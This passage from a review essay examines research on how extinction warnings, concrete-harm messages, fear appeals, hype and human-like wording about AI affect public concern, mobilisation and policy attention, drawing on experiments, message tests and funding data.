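- Study 2, in May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Nobody took part in more than one study.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, another about present harms (which the researchers call immediate risks), and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone or political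 slant.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added the questions about likelihood and impact after Study 1, because they realised that their question about capability might mix likelihood with impact.

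The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings, with adjusted *P* values in brackets. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance, so the adjustment sets a stricter standard. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating and scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
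| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

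As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of extinction risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms would have fallen. Six of the seven effects on those ratings were increases, although only the one in Study 1 was statistically significant.

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted *P* value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the paper's best evidence for distraction. Perhaps bias and job losses seem less serious when compared with human extinction.

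Study 3 did not reproduce that fall. It estimated a rise of 0.11 points, and the published *P* value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely for the people in that study. The studies differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is too small to matter much and could easily be zero.

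Participants were more concerned about present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. In Study 3, they rated AI as both more capable of causing present harms and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if taken literally, since the existential outcomes include catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps people find it hard to rate events so different in size on a ten-point scale, or don't take the largest ones quite seriously.

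This is good evidence that a few extinction headlines do not make people much less concerned about present harms. However, ratings do not measure priority, and the distraction argument is about time and effort, where more for one problem can mean less for another. Hoes and Gilardi included some ranking questions in the first two studies but based their test of distraction on the three ratings.

The studies also did not test repeated exposure. Months of extinction coverage might reduce interest in other harms, or people might tire of the extinction stories first. The studies ran in 2024, when such stories were a small part of the news. Hoes stated the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

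### Newsrooms, funders and lawmakers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, points out that the experiments are evidence against extinction warnings distracting individuals from present harms, but leave open how the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

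Allaham and colleagues found that only 7.2% of news articles reporting a negative impact of AI before late 2024 raised an existential risk. Even if every one of them had replaced an article about present harm, which is very unlikely, the loss of coverage would have been small. However, the count gives each article equal weight, and a front-page warning from a famous scientist may take up more of the public's attention than a dozen reports on privacy.

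September 2026 is a harder case. An evening newscast has only about twenty minutes, so a long report on rogue AI must displace another story, whereas a website can always publish another article. The second step of the argument holds if the displaced story was about AI fraud, but not if it was about the weather. The examples collected so far are not enough to tell which it was.

**Public interest.** An analysis of Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, found little sign that interest in extinction displaced interest in other AI topics. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. For most topics, the estimated change was indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence,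 because the method relies on the unlikely assumption that no hidden factor affected both sets of searches.

Large American foundations kept funding groups that work on present harms after extinction became news. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its grants to Gebru's institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but foundations plan grants months ahead, and the groups might have received even more without the extinction debate. The figures also cover donors who already cared about present harms, and a government research budget might respond differently.

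Swoboda and colleagues examine, claim by claim, the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms, and find most of it unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the debate, but readers can check the examples. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI came out at the height of the first wave of extinction warnings, and it covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller systems.

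Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that extinction talk gave AI executives their influence. Tobacco and energy companies influenced governments too, they point out, and usually played down the dangers of their products. On this view, AI executives would have influence whatever the subject. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer *Nature*'s complaint, because influence that comes from wealth can still grow when executives seem to be the only experts on a subject. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. They probably would not have been invited to discuss wage theft.

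The best example for those who say extinction warnings distract from present harms is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reasoning, comparing it with climate summits that give priority to global warming over local air pollution. The reasoning holds only if those processes and governments deal with the harms left to them.

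Some lawmakers have adopted the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The committee's members had heard the warnings and turned toward present harms, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. However, one committee's report does not show how a parliament spends its time.

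All this policy evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. A better test would count hearings, bills and regulators' staff hours on each kind of risk before and after September 2026, and compare countries where the extinction story received more coverage with those where it received less. It would also have to account for the possibility that legislators respond to some frames more than others, regardless of public opinion.

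Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think extinction warnings distract from present harms. He thought they had not distracted individuals or the advocacy groups that shape policy. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other since the executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

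### Whether the concerns reinforce each other

Narayanan's remark points to an alternative to the distraction argument, in which more attention to either extinction risk or present harms would also help the other.

This could happen through public opinion. Agenda-setting theory predicts that heavy coverage of extinction will lead more people to name AI as an important problem. A politician who wants to respond to them might find a law against deepfakes easier to pass than a treaty. The increases in the Zurich table fit this idea, but all except the one in Study 1 are too uncertain to establish it.

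Concern about extinction could also draw attention to present harms, because some of those harms may make catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems can raise the risk of other catastrophes without becoming superintelligent. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods leave citizens unable to agree on basic facts, their government may respond badly to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. Someone who cares only about human survival would then have a reason to care about misinformation. The paper proposes mechanisms of this kind but does not estimate how likely they are.

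Remedies for present harms and extinction risks can also overlap. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME*, Brauner and Chan argued that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. A law requiring companies to test models before release, report failures and pay for damage would catch a biased model and might also catch a dangerous one. Swoboda and colleagues similarly say that regulating current harms may reduce existential risk. They add that frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to escape regulation, since people who are more afraid of AI are likely to want more regulation.

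Some people on both sides have endorsed this position. In 2023, VentureBeat reported on a joint statement against AI harms whose signatories included Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to President Biden, publicised the statement alongside the view of a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, that both present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention".

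Some measures address only one set of concerns. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased and toxic material from training data is a sensible priority for someone worried about discrimination but might do nothing about extinction. Likewise, a ban on training more powerful models would not help a tenant whom an existing system has wrongly rejected. Remedies can also conflict. Publishing a model's internal settings lets outside researchers look for bias, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping to make a weapon.

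People who warn about extinction and people who focus on present harms can support the same safety-testing bill and still disagree about what the tests should measure. A regulator with twenty inspectors, for example, must decide how many will check hiring software and how many will check whether new models can evade human control.

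## Alarm, a sense of agency and concrete harms

Extinction warnings do not seem to reduce concern about present harms, but concern of either kind changes little unless people act on it. Someone who comes to believe that AI may kill everyone within ten years could join a campaign for a treaty, or could decide that nothing will help and stop watching the news. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied what leads people to act or give up, mostly in health campaigns, and climate researchers have run similar experiments. Tests with messages about AI are fewer and more recent.

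### How a frightening message works

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why some frightening health campaigns change behaviour and others fail. In her model, people first judge the threat. If it seems large enough to frighten them, they then judge their ability to respond. Each judgement has two parts.

Suppose a nurse watches a September 2026 report in which a researcher says there is a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans.

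1. **Severity.** She asks how bad the harm would be. Nothing could be worse, so this part of the threat is high.
2. **Susceptibility.** She asks how likely it is to happen to her. If the story reminds her of *The Terminator*, she puts the chance near zero and goes back to her dinner.
3. **Response efficacy.** If she believes the researcher, she becomes afraid and asks whether anything would work. She may have heard that companies would ignore new rules, or that China would carry on regardless.
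4. **Self-efficacy.** She asks whether she could do any of it herself. She isn't a programmer and has never written to a politician.
5. **Outcome.** If she sees no way to respond, she controls her fear and leaves the danger alone. She changes the channel, or decides that the researcher wants attention. If the report adds that her senator will vote next week on a bill requiring safety tests, and that phone calls changed his mind last year, she may ring his office.

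More alarm therefore helps when people see something useful they can do, and backfires when they don't. Under this model, polls are also harder to interpret, because a nurse who never believed the warning and one who believed it but pushed it away may both say they are not worried.

The model fits health advice better than politics because a smoker can quit alone, while stopping an AI laboratory requires other people to act. The nurse's phone call works only if the senator listens, the bill passes, companies obey it and foreign laboratories don't undo the benefit. News coverage can make people doubt any of these steps. The race frame, for example, implies that restraint at home is useless because China will not stop.

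Fear appeals fail less often than their critics suggest. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers covering 27,372 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who intend to act, for example, from 50% to about 61%. Messages worked better when they told people how to respond. The paper found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the strongest form of Witte's prediction. But most of these messages concerned health, where people can usually take a simple action.

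### Fear and agency in climate messages

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk, because one person's effort makes almost no difference to the outcome. *"Fear Won't Do It"* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reported two British studies in which people sorted and discussed images of climate change. Frightening images caught attention and made the problem seem important, but they tended to leave people feeling unable to do anything about it. Images of ordinary things, such as a thermostat or an energy-efficient house, gave people a stronger sense that they could act. The samples were small, and the researchers measured how people felt about the images, not what they did afterwards.

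In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries and included a measure of effort. One exercise presented the damage from climate change in a doom-laden style to provoke negative emotions, and its results differed sharply between outcomes.

| Outcome | Effect of the doom-laden text |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Small at best. The most effective of the 11 exercises, which made climate change feel closer to home, raised belief by 2.3% |
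| Support for climate policies | No clear change. The most effective exercise, writing a letter to someone in a future generation, raised support by 2.6% |
| Willingness to share climate information on social media | Up 12.1%, the largest rise from any exercise |
| Tree planting, in which participants did a tedious number task to have real trees planted | Down |

None of the 11 exercises increased tree planting, and several besides the frightening one also reduced it. Some participants may have been tired after the reading, so the fall is weak evidence that fear makes people give up. The rise in sharing is better established. A frightening story that people pass on keeps the subject in front of others, which would count as an effect under agenda-setting theory, even if the person who shares it does nothing more.

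A later American study compared 17 climate messages among 31,324 people. Positive messages did the most to motivate collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

Positive messages need not be cheerful. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) tested a story that contained both a loss and a response to it. The researchers recruited Americans who believed humans cause climate change but did not know the government had recently made progress on it. At the start, only 18% of participants agreed even somewhat that the government responds when citizens push for policies on issues like climate change. Political scientists call this belief external political efficacy.

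Some participants watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the large climate law that Congress passed in August 2022. Others watched the same video and then a five-minute cartoon. In the cartoon, a young woman named Annie loses her dog to a heatwave and loses hope in the government. An old man persuades her to help organise a march, thousands of people come, and a climate law follows. Control groups watched videos that left out the new law.

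Learning about the law raised belief in the government's responsiveness by only 0.07 standard deviations and had no effect on climate action. The cartoon raised the belief by a further 0.5 standard deviations, equivalent to a share rising from 50% to about 69%. It also increased donations to climate-lobbying groups by 19% and made participants 54% more likely to look for information about climate marches. The effects were still strong one to four days later in a follow-up survey, which Page and colleagues ran under another researcher's account so that participants would not connect it with the cartoon.

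Viewers felt sadder and angrier after the cartoon, but also more hopeful and much more motivated, a combination that should be effective under Witte's model. However, the cartoon had no detectable effect on efforts to email Congress, the action most directly aimed at lawmakers. The sample was also 59% Democratic and already worried about the climate. An equivalent film about AI would face a more basic problem, because its scriptwriter would need to find a real law that citizens had won.

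Some writers on AI worry more about resignation than about panic. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) objects to the message that people must get on board with AI or be left behind, because it makes a human choice look inevitable. The FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate about social issues, tested messages about bias on 7,867 American adults. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), it similarly urges communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to reduce bias.

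### The case for concrete harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply this kind of reasoning to extinction warnings. They want the public to press governments for rules that would reduce catastrophic risks, but they think talking about catastrophe is a poor way to bring that about. They give three psychological reasons:

- People defend themselves against reminders of death by minimising or rejecting them.
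- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic.
- People engage more easily with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Chatbots that harm teenagers, by contrast, are easy for any parent to imagine. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement and rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. They acknowledge that search data are a limited guide to public concern, and that they borrowed their psychological theories from other subjects without direct experimental evidence that the theories apply to AI.

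The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed Americans a nuclear war, is an awkward case for Trippenbach and colleagues. Nuclear war is an abstract and deadly subject, yet the film moved the public. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. That may be right, but it suggests that a frightening subject can mobilise people once they have something real to picture.

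Their main evidence is a message test on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and kept them similar in length. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people likeliest to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, each person saw each message about three times. The themes came out as follows:

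- **Jobs** scored highest.
- **Children** also scored very well, and its three messages performed more consistently than those on any other theme.
- **Weapons of mass destruction** had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.
- **Mental health** and **inequality** were among the themes that people tended to pick as least persuasive.
- **Existential risk** scored lowest.

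Extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Its poor results were therefore slightly less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that everyday harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health, mobilise people better than extinction. Their message test supports this for jobs and children. It did not treat relationships as a separate theme, so the evidence on those comes from polls. In their five-country survey of June 2025, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The evidence on mental health is mixed. One message, in which the speaker describes AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, greatly lowered the average for that theme. Without it, respondents chose the mental health messages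 as most and least compelling about equally often.

The method also makes people choose between messages, so one has to come last even if all of them would influence readers. There was no comparison group that read no message, so the results can't show whether the winning message influenced anyone. Focus groups gave another reason to doubt the jobs result. Participants cared deeply about work but seldom saw losing a job to AI as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

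All four authors work for organisations with a stake in campaigning. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which seeks to raise public concern about AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They had reason to favour a strategy their organisations could carry out, but they had little motive to invent the low score for extinction, because it was unwelcome to people who share their worry about catastrophe.

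Their plan depends on what they call spillover, in which anger over a teenager's suicide leads to rules, such as compulsory testing, that also cover more dangerous systems. They compare this to environmental policy, where concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda. They concede that a campaign could instead stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a model that resists human control.

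### Measuring effects against a control group

In *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen gave 3,165 Americans a short definition of AI in May 2024. Some then read a mock news article about AI's benefits, others read one about its risks, and a control group read neither. The risks described included medical errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write.

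On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points. It reduced support for further development by 0.67 and raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. It also lowered trust in science by 0.22. The benefits article improved views of AI by about half as much and had no significant effect on views of regulation.

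Support for regulation thus moved about a quarter as far as expectations did, perhaps because many people already thought regulation important. Because the article combined several harms, the researchers can't say which harm changed people's views. They contrast their results with those of an earlier experiment that used a single sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity". There, 55% of people who read the warning supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

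Unlike the previous two experiments, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) asked people to act. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, or no statement. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

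Without any statement, 64% of people already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3 and 3.5 points. Job loss, the strongest theme in Trippenbach's test, increased demand for government action without making people more willing to act themselves. Voters may have felt less need to act because the politician had promised to deal with the problem, but Battiston and colleagues did not test that.

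About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% of the sample did so, which is a reason for caution about any study that asks people what they would do. The effect on demand for intervention was no longer detectable when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later. However, a follow-up of that size could miss a small lasting effect, and Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between.

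A British experiment from March 2026 compares extinction with present harms more directly. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

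The scores are relative, with the most mobilising harm apparently set at 100, so 14 does not mean that only 14% of readers were willing to act. Extinction still came last in two countries under two different methods, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of wording. The British ranking also shows how much the results depend on which harms are tested. The American test had no environmental theme, so jobs may have ranked first partly because data centres were not an option. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) also found, in an experiment with 2,142 Americans, that messages about AI's environmental harm raised support for regulation.

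Social Change Lab had some interest in the results. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its recent donors included the Climate Emergency Fund, which might be pleased to see environmental harm come first. But the researchers assigned participants at random and registered their plan in advance, which leaves less room for a preference to affect the result.

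The forum post also compares two real campaigns. The largest protest the campaign group PauseAI had held, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. But signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, and local opposition to building projects is much older than AI. Data-centre campaigns may show that people will fight over their own water and electricity bills but reveal little about how they regard AI.

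### The case for extinction messages

People who want to talk about extinction reply that it is the danger they are trying to prevent. They argue that voters who march against chatbots for children will stop once politicians ban those chatbots. A movement that never mentioned loss of control would have no reason to ask for limits on training more powerful models, and lawmakers would have no reason to offer them. Some also think it is dishonest to hide their main concern behind a more popular one, and that journalists would eventually notice.

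Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, has urged colleagues to state the danger plainly. In his experience, officials respond better when the speaker treats it as an ordinary, sensible concern than when the speaker seems embarrassed by it. The forum post, which otherwise argues against leading with extinction, credits the three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A message that works in a private briefing may fail to build a mass movement, and vice versa.

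Advocates also think the public is easier to reach than the message tests imply. Noah Wilson's post *Effective AI Outreach*, which calls for a mass global movement, describes a pilot study in which 100 people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are too high to take at face value, because people who have just read an alarming text can easily guess the expected answer when asked whether it made them more concerned. Hoes and Gilardi compared separate groups instead and found a much smaller effect.

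A better argument is that the public has not had the long exposure to the extinction frame that its critics describe. Trippenbach and colleagues write that three years of prominence produced no mass mobilisation, but fewer than 3% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024 raised an existential risk. Evidence on whether the public has lost interest is inconsistent. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, while the forum post says that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite polling by the Seismic Foundation, so they are probably comparing different questions.

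Campaigners have been looking for a better way to explain AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area that April, where a panel discussed how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. The speakers included Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer.

The research firm Engagious tested messages in favour of AI safety rules on separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who reacted to each message as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

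For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. The new version also admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it dropped a weak argument that AI makes people stupid. Because these were focus groups without random assignment, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the account of the break-in.

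Still, the result complicates the choice between extinction and concrete harms, because a break-in that had already happened to a real company made people take a future catastrophe more seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months before the break-in, when writers of extinction messages had fewer real events to cite. Repeating the test with a message about Hugging Face would show whether people are put off by the subject of extinction or only by how vague it is.

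In the July sessions, participants supported all six proposed measures, including emergency shutdown switches and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that domestic rules would not bind China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals thought companies would ignore the rules or officials would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

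## Hype, and the charge that warnings are marketing

Conservatives in Engagious' July sessions were not convinced by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei's worries about catastrophe. All three run companies that sell AI, and in September 2026 writers on the left and the right argued that the industry's warnings were advertising. Many of the same writers also called the warnings exaggerated. The two complaints need different evidence, because even an accurate warning may greatly help a company's sales, and an exaggerated one may not help at all.

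### Hype, criti-hype and the marketing frame

Researchers disagree about what makes a claim hype. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes the philosopher Placani, who defines hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". By that definition, a claim must be wrong to be hype. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) counts any claim about AI's abilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support, even if it later proves right. If a company had announced in 2021, without publishing any tests, that AI would soon write working software, the claim would have been hype by the second definition but not by the first. A reporter covering a new prediction can apply only the second definition, because nobody knows yet whether the prediction will come true.

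Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues, in *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, argue that exaggeration is only part of hype, which also affects which projects get funded and which futures people take seriously. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that some people, above all charismatic leaders, are much better placed than others to create it. Muniesa (2026), in *Hype, Paranoia, and the Fascist Propensity in Tech*, points out that the word can also refer to alarm, so an extinction warning can be hype just as a product launch can.

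Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). A hypothetical firm illustrates how criti-hype differs from related ideas. The firm sells a camera that it claims can tell whether job applicants are lying.

| Invented sentence | What it is | What would settle it |
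|---|---|---|
| "A new camera can see what job applicants are hiding." | Hype | A test of the camera |
| "Employers will soon see everything we hide, and the law must stop them." | Criti-hype | A test of the camera, which the critic has not thought to ask for |
| "The outcry suits the firm, because it makes the camera sound powerful." | Marketing frame | Evidence of what the firm gains |
| "The camera is guessing, and it costs honest people jobs." | Ordinary criticism | A test of the camera |

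The marketing sentence could be true whether or not the camera works. The other three all depend on what the camera can do.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, describes an example from the European Union's AI Act. Early drafts treated emotion-reading software as a tool for mass manipulation, which assumes that it works. Campaigners then persuaded the drafters to focus on the harm the software was actually doing. The paper concedes that criti-hype, or criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology, may rouse the public and perhaps governments. But it argues that rules aimed at an imagined danger can miss ordinary ones, such as bad hiring software.

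The word's meaning has since shifted. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, uses it for companies that criticise themselves to make their technology look powerful. Seymour also applies it to people inside the industry. Vinsel was complaining about gullible critics, and according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he later scolded academics who study the newest hyped technology and neglect the ones already hurting people. Using one word for both gullible critics and calculating executives makes it easy to accuse someone of salesmanship when the evidence shows only that they believed a company's claims.

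### Does human-like wording create hype?

Two experiments suggest that editors would not reduce hype much by changing the verbs in headlines where AI "thinks", "decides" or "wants". Critics of hype often object to such headlines, and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* argues that this language helps to produce the misunderstandings on which hype depends.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented eight pairs of products, such as two tutoring apps or two health-diagnosis services. They wrote a human-like description and a plain one for each product, all under 80 words. The 954 participants saw pairs side by side, with one product described each way, and chose the one they would trust more or the one they thought would give its users better results. When asked about personal trust, they chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times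 out of 4,985, or 51%, a difference from half that chance could explain.

The type of product mattered more. People leaned towards human-like wording for recommendation apps and personal assistants, but leaned against it for drones in the first of the two studies. Many participants wrote that they distrusted both products and had picked the lesser of two evils. Emily Bender, a prominent critic of human-like language about AI, was one of the researchers, but the results gave her position little support.

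In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to how newspaper readers form views about AI and society than choosing between invented apps. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from Americans on Prolific and kept the 815 from people who answered at least seven of nine reading questions correctly. Participants completed one survey about AI before reading a seven- or eight-page packet assembled from three published articles, and another afterward.

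Four of the packets were neutral. Two explained large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two explained recommendation systems, which choose what Netflix or Amazon suggests. The packets in each pair gave the same facts in different words. One version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The surveys measured 13 outcomes, including opinions on who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans may lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

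An ordinary significance test can't show that wording makes no difference. It can only fail to find a difference, and a study that is too small will also fail to find one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

BF = P(results if there is an effect) ÷ P(results if there is no effect)

A factor of 3 means that the results are three times as probable if the wording has an effect as they are if it has none, and a factor of one-third means the reverse. Anything between the two is weak evidence either way. A factor of 3 would raise someone's confidence in an effect from 50% to 75%. The calculation needs an assumption about how large a real effect would be, so the researchers repeated it with the assumed size halved and then increased by half. The results stayed broadly the same.

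When Hou and colleagues combined the results for recommendation systems and language models, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers. The results for each technology were less consistent, as one would expect from smaller groups. For recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on ten outcomes and was inconclusive on three. For language models, it favoured no effect on seven and was inconclusive on five, and there was weak evidence that wording mattered on the question about teachers. Hou and colleagues don't claim the effect is exactly zero, and they did not test repeated exposure.

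### The Doomsday packet

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people unedited excerpts on the severe dangers of AI, which they called the Doomsday packet, to check that one reading session could change anyone's mind.

It could, on some questions. The table compares the change in this group with the changes in the four groups that read neutral packets. Answers are on five-point scales in every row except the last.

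| Outcome | Doomsday packet | Neutral packets | Bayes factor for a change in the Doomsday group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 | 147,324 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 | 37 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 | 0.7 (inconclusive) |
| AI will match or beat doctors in 10–20 years | 35% to 31% | −6 to 0 points | 0.4 (inconclusive) |

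Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. That is normally a weak design, since people may answer differently the second time because they have already thought about the subject. But the researchers also gave neutral packets to other readers at random, and those readers can serve as a rough control group. Their views of AI's effect on society became slightly more positive while the Doomsday readers' views became clearly more negative, which makes a real effect likely. Some Doomsday readers may still have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

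People who had read about rogue AI agreed less afterward that humans may lose control, but the second survey used different and stronger statements, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group and fell least among the Doomsday readers, so the packet may have increased their worry, though the study was not designed to measure that.

The researchers also asked everyone to describe a chatbot conversation in their own words, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. Readers in the doomsday group used more of them after reading than before. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.67, which is below 3.

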